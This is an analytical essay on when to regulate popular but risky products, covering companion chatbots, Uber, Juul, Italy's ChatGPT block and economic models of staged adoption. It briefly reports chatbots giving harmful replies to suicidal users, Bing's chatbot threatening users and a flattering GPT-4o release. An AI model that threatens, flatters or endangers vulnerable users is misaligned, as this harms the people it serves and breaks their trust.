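### Evidence that chatbots help

Loneliness is a serious health problem, so a product that relieved it could do a lot of good. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a meta-analysis of 70 studies in which social isolation, loneliness and living alone were each associated with a 26% to 32% higher likelihood of early death.

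Some experiments have found that AI companions can help users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes research in which talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-oriented chatbot, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The researchers attributed the effect to people's sense of being heard. In a six-week study of college students, being assigned a companion designed for wellness improved well-being compared with not being assigned one.

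The measured effect also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In another experiment, texting a randomly chosen student every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, though the comparison somewhat favoured the humans because the pairs had first met briefly in person. Using a chatbot may be better than spending the evening watching videos but worse than calling a friend, so the average effect across people who would otherwise have done one or the other could easily be close to zero.

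Most trials of whether chatbots provide relief have been short, and relief over a week doesn't rule out dependence over a year. Some drugs similarly ease a symptom at first but cause problems with long use. A person could truthfully report that a chatbot made them feel better every night while they gradually stopped seeing other people.

The evidence is better for chatbots designed as therapy than for companion chatbots. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, finds more randomised trials of therapy chatbots, with promising but mixed effects on symptoms, while research on companions relies more on interviews and surveys. It reports that dependence and reduced human contact have been documented in some groups of users, but that nobody has yet measured the effect on the whole population.

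In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or questionnaires alone. Unlike the OpenAI–MIT study, this pilot trial included a group without a chatbot. It also tested the general product that most people use. But with about 62 people in each group, it could reliably detect only substantial differences, of around half a standard deviation or more, and could miss a modest benefit or harm.

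### Teenagers and people in crisis

Neither the OpenAI–MIT trial nor the study of ChatGPT conversations covered teenagers. The main evidence on them is a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, published in 2025 by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families. Of those surveyed, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and about half used one regularly. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that 12% of the same group had used companions for emotional or mental health support. That would be about 2.5 million American teenagers.

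The survey shows that the use is common, but not whether it is harmful. About a third of the teenagers who used companions said a companion had done or said something that made them uncomfortable, but most companion users also said they spent more time with real friends than with AI. Teenagers who turn to a chatbot for support may have nobody else to ask, or may be avoiding a parent who would help, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

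In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of its users, including teenagers, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

These numbers are alarming, but people had suicidal crises before ChatGPT. A US government survey found that about 1.4% of American adults made a suicide plan in 2023. If each of them talked to a chatbot about it in six different weeks of the year, the weekly share would be 0.16%, close to what OpenAI reported. If they did so in only one week, the share would be about 0.03%, and OpenAI's figure would be about five times the expected share. Even then, the excess could exist because people in despair turn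 to ChatGPT when they want someone to talk to late at night.

OpenAI tested an updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and judged that 91% of its replies met the company's standard, up from 77%. OpenAI wrote both the standard and the test. It deliberately chose hard cases, so the 9% of replies that fell short is not the failure rate in ordinary use. But with more than a million users having such conversations every week, even a 1% failure rate would mean over 10,000 people a week got a bad answer.

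### Lawsuits and age limits

Families have sued over some chatbots' answers. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with one of the site's characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states.

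Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, who had talked about suicide with ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, arguing that their son had bypassed its safeguards and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help. The same month, other plaintiffs filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.

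These cases involve less argument than the Autopilot cases about what the product did, because a chatbot leaves a full transcript, which the family may be able to read on the person's own phone. The dispute is over cause, since a jury has to decide whether someone who was already suffering would have lived without the conversations. A transcript can't show that, and a settlement leaves the question open. Lawsuits also don't reveal people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide, so court records will always be one-sided.

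Companies responded mostly by separating children from adults. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI added parental controls, and by January 2026 it had introduced software in most markets that estimates whether a user is under 18. It has also been working on a less restricted version of ChatGPT for adults, so it uses the age estimate both to protect minors and to decide who gets fewer restrictions.

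Software that estimates age from behaviour can mistake adults for minors and minors for adults. If 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults, it would restrict 90 teenagers and 45 adults. A third of the restricted accounts would belong to adults, and 10 teenagers would get the adult version. Adults can lift the restriction by proving their age, but the missed teenagers have no reason to report the error.

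### What governments did

Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT in 2023 over privacy, but rules aimed at emotional harm came later. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers, and how they make money from keeping people engaged. The agency was using its power to study an industry, so it did not accuse any company of breaking the law. It could obtain internal data like the data OpenAI volunteered about people in crisis, though companies can ask it to keep their data confidential.

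A month later, California passed a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. An operator must tell users that they are talking to software if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

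The law is cautious, and few people would object to what it requires. It is unclear whether reminding users that they are talking to a chatbot helps. Seat belt buzzers in the early 1970s barely changed what drivers did, and someone three hours into a conversation with a chatbot generally knows it is a chatbot. On the day he signed the law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared that the bill would amount to a ban, since no company could easily show that its chatbot met this condition.

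From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. These reports have the same weakness as the crash reports on driver assistance, because the law does not require operators to include the number of users or hours of conversation. A rise in referrals could therefore mean more people in crisis, better detection or more users.

School districts have gone further than legislators. In September 2026, as Education Week reported, New York City banned students in elementary and middle schools from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. A district can act quickly because it controls its classrooms and devices and doesn't have to prove that a product is defective. It can't control what a student does on a phone at home, where conversations about loneliness or self-harm are more likely to happen. The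 bans therefore mainly address learning, and would do little about the harms in the lawsuits even if every school adopted them.

### When the chatbot acts for the user

Agents, which carry out tasks using a person's accounts, are now spreading through the same channels. At its September 2026 conference, OpenAI introduced agents that can take on continuing responsibilities and opened ChatGPT to outside developers' products. A chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if somebody follows it, but an agent with access to email or a bank account can send the message or make the payment itself. Its mistakes may harm people who never chose to use it. Suppose an agent handles 20 tasks a day for each user and makes one serious mistake in every 10,000 tasks. A typical user would go more than a year without seeing one, and would reasonably tell friends that the agent works. Across 10 million users,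 there would be 20,000 such mistakes a day.

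## Does popularity make a risky product harder to regulate?

Popularity could make a risky product harder to regulate or make regulation more likely, and there are examples of both. By October 2025, when California passed its law on companion chatbots, more than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week. A regulator who acts that late has to restrict something many people like, and they may resist. But a harmful product with that many users also harms more people, and their cases reach newspapers and courts.

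### Why users resist

When a regulator restricts a popular product, its users notice at once, but the people the restriction protects usually never find out. Suppose a rule takes away convenience worth $50 a year from each of 1 million users and prevents ten deaths a year. At $10 million per statistical life, the rule costs users $50 million a year and provides $100 million in benefits. If only 2% of users complain, legislators receive 20,000 messages against the rule, but they don't hear from the ten people it would save because nobody knows who those people are.

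Some companies make this imbalance part of their business plan. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies that enter a business whose success depends heavily on changing the law. They often start selling while their legal position is unclear, try to grow "too big to ban", and ask their customers for help when officials object. When Virginia ordered the ride-hailing company Uber to stop operating, Uber sent its Virginia customers the contact details of an official involved, and hundreds emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told regulators not to interfere with Uber's drivers.

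According to Pollman and Barry, a company using this tactic needs to add users quickly, contact them easily and appeal to people on both high and modest incomes. The mix of incomes helps because wealthy voters have more influence over policy, while people who struggle to pay the rent make more sympathetic advocates. Popular chatbots meet all three conditions. The tactic also works better on mayors and legislators than on judges. The file-sharing service Napster was still gaining users when it lost in federal court, and it went bankrupt.

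Pollman and Barry think popular support is usually a good sign that a change in the law is worthwhile, but they name exceptions. Voters may support a change that burdens people outside their own city or state, or they may not understand what they are giving up. Driver assistance raises similar problems, because it may endanger pedestrians and its users may not understand the risks they are taking.

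### Uber in New York

Uber had fewer than 100 cars in New York City in 2011. By July 2015 it had 25,000, compared with 13,000 yellow taxis (Lemire, 2015, *NYC strikes Uber deal*). Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration blamed this growth for congestion in Manhattan and proposed capping it at 1% during a year-long study.

Uber used its app to campaign against the cap. It added a "de Blasio" button that showed a 25-minute wait for a car and directed users to a petition. It offered free rides to a protest at City Hall, and the city received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Uber claimed in television advertisements that the cap would destroy 10,000 jobs, as Engadget reported in *New York City halts its plan to slow down Uber* (2015). In the same advertisements, it accused the mayor of siding with taxi owners who had donated to him. Governor Andrew Cuomo and several celebrities also opposed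 the cap, according to Quartz's *Uber wins its fight against New York City mayor Bill de Blasio*.

The city dropped the cap on 22 July, the day before the council was due to vote, in return for a four-month study and more data on Uber's rides. Council staff said the cap would have passed, so the campaign seems to have swayed mainly the mayor's office.

The study did not support the cap. It found that app-based cars had mostly replaced yellow taxi trips and did not appear to be causing the extra congestion (Cuza, 2016, *City Hall Releases Report on Impact of For-Hire Vehicles Like Uber*). The administration abandoned the cap in January 2016. Uber's customers had helped to stop a rule whose main justification turned out to be wrong, or at least premature.

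In August 2018 the council passed a similar measure by 39 votes to 6 (De La Hoz, 2018, *City Council Passes Cap on For-Hire Vehicles*). The city stopped issuing new licences for 12 months, except for wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The measure also let the city's taxi regulator set minimum pay for drivers and limit the number of cars after a study. Uber said the freeze would threaten one of the city's few reliable forms of transport.

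By then the people harmed by Uber's growth were more visible. In the transcript of the signing, *Mayor de Blasio Holds Public Hearing and Signs For-Hire Vehicles Legislation* (New York City Mayor's Office, 2018), de Blasio cited a study that found 85% of for-hire drivers earned poverty wages. He honoured drivers who had died and thanked the brother of one of them. Drivers had also organised, as Uber's customers had in 2015.

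Uber's popularity probably delayed a cap by about three years, though a cap in 2015 would have rested on weak evidence. The fight was more about traffic and pay than physical danger. Uber's push for less insurance and lighter background checks than regulators wanted is closer to the problem of regulating a risky product.

### Juul and teenagers

Wide use also makes a rare harm easier to see. If a product seriously harms one person per 100,000 user-years, 10,000 users would produce about one case in a decade, and probably nobody would connect it to the product. Ten million users would produce 100 cases a year, enough for doctors to notice a pattern and for journalists and lawyers to find the affected families.

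Juul, a nicotine e-cigarette shaped like a USB stick, went on sale in the United States in 2015. Since August 2016 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the power to require e-cigarette makers to get authorisation before selling their products, but for years it chose not to enforce the requirement, according to The Hospitalist, a medical news publication.

Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues (2018) found in *Use of Electronic Cigarettes and Any Tobacco Product* that the share of high-school students who had used an e-cigarette in the past month rose from 11.7% in 2017 to 20.8%, or about 3 million students, in 2018. They thought devices like Juul were the likely reason. By December 2018, Juul made up about three-quarters of US e-cigarette sales, according to *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type*.

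In September 2018 the FDA issued more than 1,300 warning letters and fines to retailers that had sold e-cigarettes to minors. In November Juul moved mango and three other flavours from shops to its website, which checked buyers' ages. But it kept selling mint in shops, although mint and mango were high-school students' favourites, according to *High school students' use of JUUL pod flavors*. In December the Surgeon General declared youth vaping an epidemic. E-cigarette use among high-school students still reached 27.5% in 2019.

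In January 2020 the FDA gave companies 30 days to stop selling flavoured e-cigarette cartridges other than tobacco and menthol. *FDA announces enforcement plan for some flavored e-cigs* (Glantz, 2020) explains that every e-cigarette then on the market was already illegal under existing law, and that the announcement was a non-binding statement of how the agency would enforce that law.

The new policy did not target disposable e-cigarettes. Their sales began to climb in August 2019, and by May 2020 they made up about a fifth of the market. Most disposables came in flavours other than tobacco, menthol or mint, so some users probably switched to products that the FDA was not pursuing. E-cigarette use among high-school students fell to 11.3% in 2021, but the survey had moved from classrooms to the internet during the pandemic, which may explain part of the fall.

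In 2022 the FDA banned Juul's products, but the ban went on hold a month later after the company appealed, as ARY News reported in *US FDA approves Juul's tobacco and menthol e-cigarettes* (2025). In July 2025 the agency authorised the device with tobacco and menthol cartridges for adults aged 21 and over. The FDA found, based partly on a two-year study, that many adult smokers had switched completely to Juul. Juul got its authorisation ten years after it went on sale, using evidence it could collect because the FDA had let it stay on the market.

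Juul's rapid uptake clearly led to restrictions, but the users who worried officials were mostly too young to buy it legally. Politicians could protect those users without taking the product away from adults. If all of Juul's users had been adults, the same growth might have brought a much weaker response.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy acted against ChatGPT four months after its launch. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that a data breach on 20 March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked the service there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on people's data, had not properly told them about it and did not check users' ages.

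In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, give a lawful basis for training on it and let people object. It also had to ask users' ages and run an information campaign. OpenAI made enough changes for ChatGPT to return on 28 April, less than a month after it had gone offline.

These conditions were fairly easy to meet. A privacy notice, an objection form and an age question left the chatbot about as useful as before, while OpenAI lost users each day the block continued. The Garante might have faced a much longer fight if it had demanded proof that ChatGPT's answers were safe.

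In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI and ordered a six-month information campaign, according to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025). A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Garante's decision as the only final action of its kind in Europe under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

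The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's order because the Garante lacked jurisdiction, and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under EU rules, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such base at the time of the breach, but it had set one up in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision. The annulment is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT's popularity protected OpenAI. Delay did help the company, though, by giving it time to set up in Ireland.

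### People who use AI and want it slowed

People can support a product and still want it regulated. In September 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults, and 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share who thought it was too quick was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In a February survey, 63% called the pace too quick, and about one adult in four used a chatbot every day (Pew Research Center, 2026, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*).

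Many people who use AI, or expect to use it more, must also have concerns about it. In an Ipsos poll described in RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*, 63% of adults said AI products made them nervous, and 63% expected to use AI tools more. At least 26% of adults must therefore have been in both groups (63 + 63 − 100). Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports another poll, in which 53% of voters used AI every week and 81% wanted presidential candidates to have a clear plan for regulating it and protecting jobs. By the same calculation, at least 34% of voters used AI every week and wanted such a plan.

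Heavy users of AI have a better opinion of its impact than light users do, but more of them still see it as negative than positive. In early 2026, 34% of heavy users took a negative view and 23% a positive one, compared with 47% and 15% of light users, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026).

Using AI is compatible with wanting it slowed. One person who stops using a chatbot has no effect on the pace of AI and may fall behind colleagues who keep using it. A rule for everyone would remove that disadvantage. Similarly, drivers can want a lower speed limit and still keep up with traffic until the limit changes. People may also worry about other effects of AI, such as losing their jobs, while seeing little danger in a chatbot that drafts their letters.

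But these polls are a poor guide to how people would react to a particular rule, because respondents lose nothing by saying AI should slow down. In 1965 a clear majority of Americans wanted a law requiring seat belts in new cars, but in 1974 owners' complaints helped persuade Congress to ban the interlock requirement. Politicians may therefore face broad but mild support for regulating AI and much stronger opposition from users of whichever product they restrict. They may also get little credit for acting, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

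### Comparing the cases

The intervals in this table are rough, because there is no agreed point at which a product reaches mass use.

| Product | From mass use to first binding rule | What triggered the rule | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars without a seat belt interlock | Decades | Few people wore belts | No, Congress banned the requirement in 1974 |
| Airbags that endangered children | About five years, to the 2000 rule on safer designs | Deaths of children and small women | Yes |
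| Ride-hailing in New York | About three years, 2015 to 2018 | Traffic and drivers' pay | The freeze was for 12 months, with power to limit numbers later |
| Juul | The rule came first, in 2016, and broad enforcement came within two years of the 2018 surge | Use by teenagers | Partly: the 2022 ban went on hold, and the FDA later authorised two flavours |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Four months from launch | A data breach and privacy concerns | The block ended on conditions, and a court annulled the later fine |
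| Companion chatbots in California | About two years after ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users | Concern about suicide and children | In force since January 2026 |
| Tesla's FSD | No federal rule limits its use, but crash reporting has applied since 2021 | Crashes | NHTSA loosened the reporting order in 2025 |
| Waymo's freeway rides in California | About a year | Cars entering closed lanes | Yes, until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem |

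Eight well-known cases can't establish how popularity affects regulation. They leave out products so popular that no official dared to propose a rule, and dangerous products that regulators dealt with before many people had heard of them. A better test would follow one product in many places, for example by comparing cities where Uber had many riders when officials first proposed limits with cities where it had few.

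Other explanations fit these cases at least as well as popularity does. The Garante and California's Department of Motor Vehicles acted within days of an incident because they already had the power to stop a service, whereas New York's cap and California's chatbot law needed new legislation. Children were among the people at risk from Juul, airbags and companion chatbots, and they attract more sympathy than adults who chose a product for themselves. Large companies can also pay for advertising and lawyers, and popular products tend to make companies large, so the effect of a company's money is impossible to separate from that of its users in these cases.

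Most of the restrictions that lasted let users keep much of what they liked. New York froze new licences but let the cars already on the road keep operating, adults can still buy Juul, and Waymo still drives on California's city streets. The interlock requirement, which did not last, affected owners every time they started their cars.

New York's 2015 proposal is an exception, since it too would have let existing cars keep operating. But Uber's app had shown riders a forecast of 25-minute waits under the plan, and the city withdrew the proposal before the forecast could be tested.

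## When is it better to wait, and when to learn from use?

A regulator who acts before a product becomes popular meets less resistance but has less evidence. If the regulator holds the product back until there is evidence, people go without something that is probably good. The better choice depends mostly on how people find out about harm and whether anyone can withdraw the product later.

### A two-period example

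Suppose a new product has a 20% chance of being harmful, and at the start nobody knows whether it is. There are two periods. In each period, if everyone who wants the product uses it, society gains 1 unit if it is good and loses 6 if it is harmful. On average, a period of full use is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 6, or −0.4.

| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never allow the product | 0 | 0 | 0 |
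| Full release, and nobody can withdraw it | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Full release, then withdrawal if harm appears | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| A 10% trial that reveals the truth, then release if good | −0.04 | 0.8 | 0.76 |
| A 10% trial that catches a harmful product 30% of the time | −0.04 | 0, because release still does not pay | −0.04 |

Full release is worth 0.4 if the seller can withdraw a harmful product and −0.8 if it can't, so allowing it makes sense only if withdrawal is at least two-thirds likely to work. That condition is hard to meet for a popular product. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but the FDA's 2022 ban on Juul was soon put on hold.

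A trial that shows whether the product is harmful is better still, because society takes a tenth of the risk and learns just as much. But a trial that catches only 30% of harmful products is nearly useless here. Of 100 products like this one, all 80 good ones pass, and so do 14 of the 20 harmful ones, so 14.9% of those that pass are harmful. The loss from a harmful product is six times the gain from a good one, so release is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below one in seven, or 14.3%. Full release after the product passes is therefore worth about −0.04 a period, and the regulator should still refuse.

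Trials are usually this weak when the harm is rare. Suppose an app is worth $14 a year to each user and, if harmful, kills one user in 100,000 each year. At $10 million per statistical life, that is a loss of $100 per user, about seven times the benefit, as in the example. If 360,000 people want the app, a one-year trial with 10% of them (36,000 people) has about a 30% chance of including even one death caused by the app, compared with 97% for a year of full release. Both figures assume that investigators would recognise that the app caused the death, which is optimistic when the same harm also happens to people who don't use it.

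A second trial of the same strength that also found no harm would lower the estimated chance of harm to about 11%, and release would then be worth about 0.24 a period. But this holds only if the second trial has an independent chance of detecting the harm. Repeating a short trial in adults adds nothing if the harm takes three years to develop or falls mainly on teenagers.

### Evidence from time and evidence from use

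Whether economists who model this problem advise waiting or hurrying depends largely on where they assume the evidence comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that evidence comes with time. Each industry in their model can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may lead to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at random, and its rate does not depend on how many industries have switched. Each year without a disaster therefore makes one a little less likely. Some industries that have switched cannot go back, so the best plan is to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later.

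An earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), includes a numerical example. It assumes a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before a disaster arrives if one is coming, and that half the industries that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8. The technology that adds more to growth deserves more caution because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a delay of a few years matters little when the future is long and prosperous.

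The economists chose those numbers as inputs, and learning in their illustration is very slow. After twenty years without a disaster, the chance of one falls from 20% to about 8%, and after forty years it falls to about 3%. If evidence arrived faster, the best plan would be to adopt faster. The more durable result is that companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage.

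Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using the product. In his model, the chance of detecting a harmful product equals the share of people using it, so a 10% trial has a 10% chance of detecting the harm. Gans finds that when the seller can withdraw the product, the best choice is always a full launch or none at all. In the two-period example, a 10% launch loses 0.04, a half-scale launch breaks even and a full launch gains 0.4. A full launch is worthwhile in this example if the initial chance of harm is below 25%, compared with 14% if the seller could not learn and withdraw.

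Gans also works out how the prospect of learning should change the speed of adoption. His optimist is a regulator who would allow the product on the evidence already available.

| Where evidence comes from | Seller can withdraw the product | Nobody can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists may speed up |
| Laboratory work or time | No change | Optimists should slow down, and pessimists should not change |

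A pessimist might speed up a launch because a little early use could reveal that the product is safe after all. But in the two-period example, a launch of any size loses money on average if nobody can withdraw the product and learning depends on use.

Evidence about real products comes from both laboratory tests and ordinary use, in different proportions. Gans thinks laboratory evidence works well when laboratory conditions resemble ordinary use, as they often do for medicines and building materials, and less well when a product changes how people behave. Driver assistance and companion chatbots both change behaviour. For example, tests on a track can't show how attentive a driver will be after a year of uneventful commuting.

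*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning. A company decides how fast to scale up a technology and may know more than the regulator about the risks. It is also keener than society to go ahead, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the company has learned or exactly how keen it is, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best when both are as unfavourable as possible.

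The best policy is a cap on scale in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes. If a company keener than society to expand still holds back, it has probably learned something that would make society want to hold back too, so the regulator has no reason to interfere. At the cap, the company's wish to go further is poor evidence that it should, and the cap stops it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that no other policy gives the same guarantee without tempting the regulator to abandon it later.

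The proof assumes that use of a technology can never fall and that the regulator can enforce the cap. If sellers can easily withdraw a product, Gans's argument for a large early launch becomes much stronger. If companies can evade the cap, the guarantee no longer holds. The model also includes only one company, so a regulator facing several would have to divide the cap among them. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say who should set the cap or how anyone would monitor it.

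They think caution has drawbacks. In their view, the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems looks premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from continued scaling and it caused no significant harm. But a good outcome is only weak evidence that the risk was worth taking.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) explains why a tax without a hard limit can fail. When a harm is rare and severe, each period without harm makes a company slightly more confident, so it may always be just confident enough to continue, even though society would stop given the same evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses the Challenger space shuttle to warn against relying on a clean record. Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986, but nine safe flights can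 rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above about 28% per flight.

### What delay can cost

Waiting for safer driverless cars may lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares allowing driverless cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long run under any of the conditions the researchers explored, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

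RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes one pair of scenarios out of 500. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020 at 10% safer than human drivers, improve to 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, they arrive in 2040 already nearly perfect, account for 80% of miles driven after 30 years, and save 580,000.

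Very little of that gap comes from the cars being slightly safer at the start. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so cars that were 10% safer and drove a tenth of all miles would have saved about 370 lives a year. Most of the gap comes from the cars starting to spread 20 years sooner and from the assumption that they improve as they drive more miles. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that the two policies could lead to similar numbers of deaths if the cars improved quickly without wide release, but they consider this implausible.

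Waymo's cars have driven 270 million miles without a driver, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. IIHS found that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. A small fleet has therefore come close to the 75% mark, at least for crashes on city streets. This weakens the case both for releasing cars that are barely better than people and for keeping Waymo off streets like those where its cars have already proved safer.

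The result also depends on the model's assumptions. RAND says the model works out the consequences of whatever the user assumes about how fast the cars will spread and improve, and does not predict either. Running five hundred scenarios therefore can't test a premise they all share. RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said that he had no influence on the work. That is a reason to examine the premises closely, which the model makes fairly easy.

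Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, raise several objections to releasing cars as soon as they are slightly safer:

- Nobody can identify such a car at launch. By Kalra and Paddock's own figures, showing that a fleet kills 20% fewer people takes 11 billion miles, and RAND acknowledges that there is no accepted way to tell when a car has passed the threshold.
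- A car can be safer than average while its automation makes it more dangerous, because features such as automatic emergency braking hide the difference. In one analysis they cite, early users of an automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off.
- One faulty update can cause many severe crashes at once, so a fleet's past record may be a poor guide to its future.
- People on the road today bear extra risk so that people on the road later will be safer.

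The last objection matters little if the cars are already safer than the drivers they replace, because present road users then benefit too, but it matters a lot if the cars are worse at first and their makers are counting on later improvement. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry, which would cause more deaths than a moderate delay. She thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect.

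Cities now face this dispute as they decide whether to admit driverless taxis. According to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, enthusiasts say that political resistance is holding back a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* argues that there is no excuse for delaying proven vehicles, though it accepts that Waymo is not ready to operate everywhere.

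Savings on that scale would require driverless cars to do most of the country's driving. A service with 1,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would replace 50 million miles of human driving, in which about 0.6 people would die. Delaying the service for a year would therefore lead directly to less than one extra death on average. The number would be higher if the delay also slowed later growth, but a city can reasonably start with a modest fleet and check the results.

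The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known argument against delaying medicines until they are proven to work. In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that a drug worked before selling it. Peltzman (1973) counted an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with a single active compound not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he concluded that consumers' losses from the law substantially outweighed its benefit.

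According to the libertarian magazine Reason, he also weighed the benefit of using two more years of testing to prevent a disaster like thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects. His conclusion depends on the assumptions that the law caused the fall in new drugs and that the missing drugs were worth roughly what patients and doctors would have paid for them. Willingness to pay is a doubtful measure of a medicine's value when buyers can't easily judge its effects. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) commented on the study two years later. The political scientist Seidman wrote in 1977 that policymakers had received such studies very coldly, and noted that nobody knows the risks or benefits precisely.

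The pandemic offers a clearer example of harm from delay. *Peltzman Revisited* estimates that faster vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. A shorter review was valuable because regulators still had results from trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and the disease was killing large numbers of people every day. Companion chatbots have not been through trials of that size, and delaying them would not do comparable harm.

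### How much proof should a regulator need?

Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence of harm before governments restrict AI. Seventeen academics argued in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make major commitments. California Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar argument when he vetoed an AI safety bill that year.

Casper and colleagues reply that setting a high bar for evidence can prevent that evidence from being gathered. Companies choose what to disclose, slow or diffuse harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on disasters that have never happened. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by demanding more research. Casper and colleagues also point out that five of the seventeen academics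 had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Those ties are a reason to check the academics' argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

Regulators can just as easily act too early. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the case for "permissionless innovation", in which governments mostly enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. Its supporters fear that if regulators act on speculation, people will lose useful products and nobody will notice what they have missed. Newsom vetoed the stricter bill on children's chatbots in 2025 because of a similar worry.

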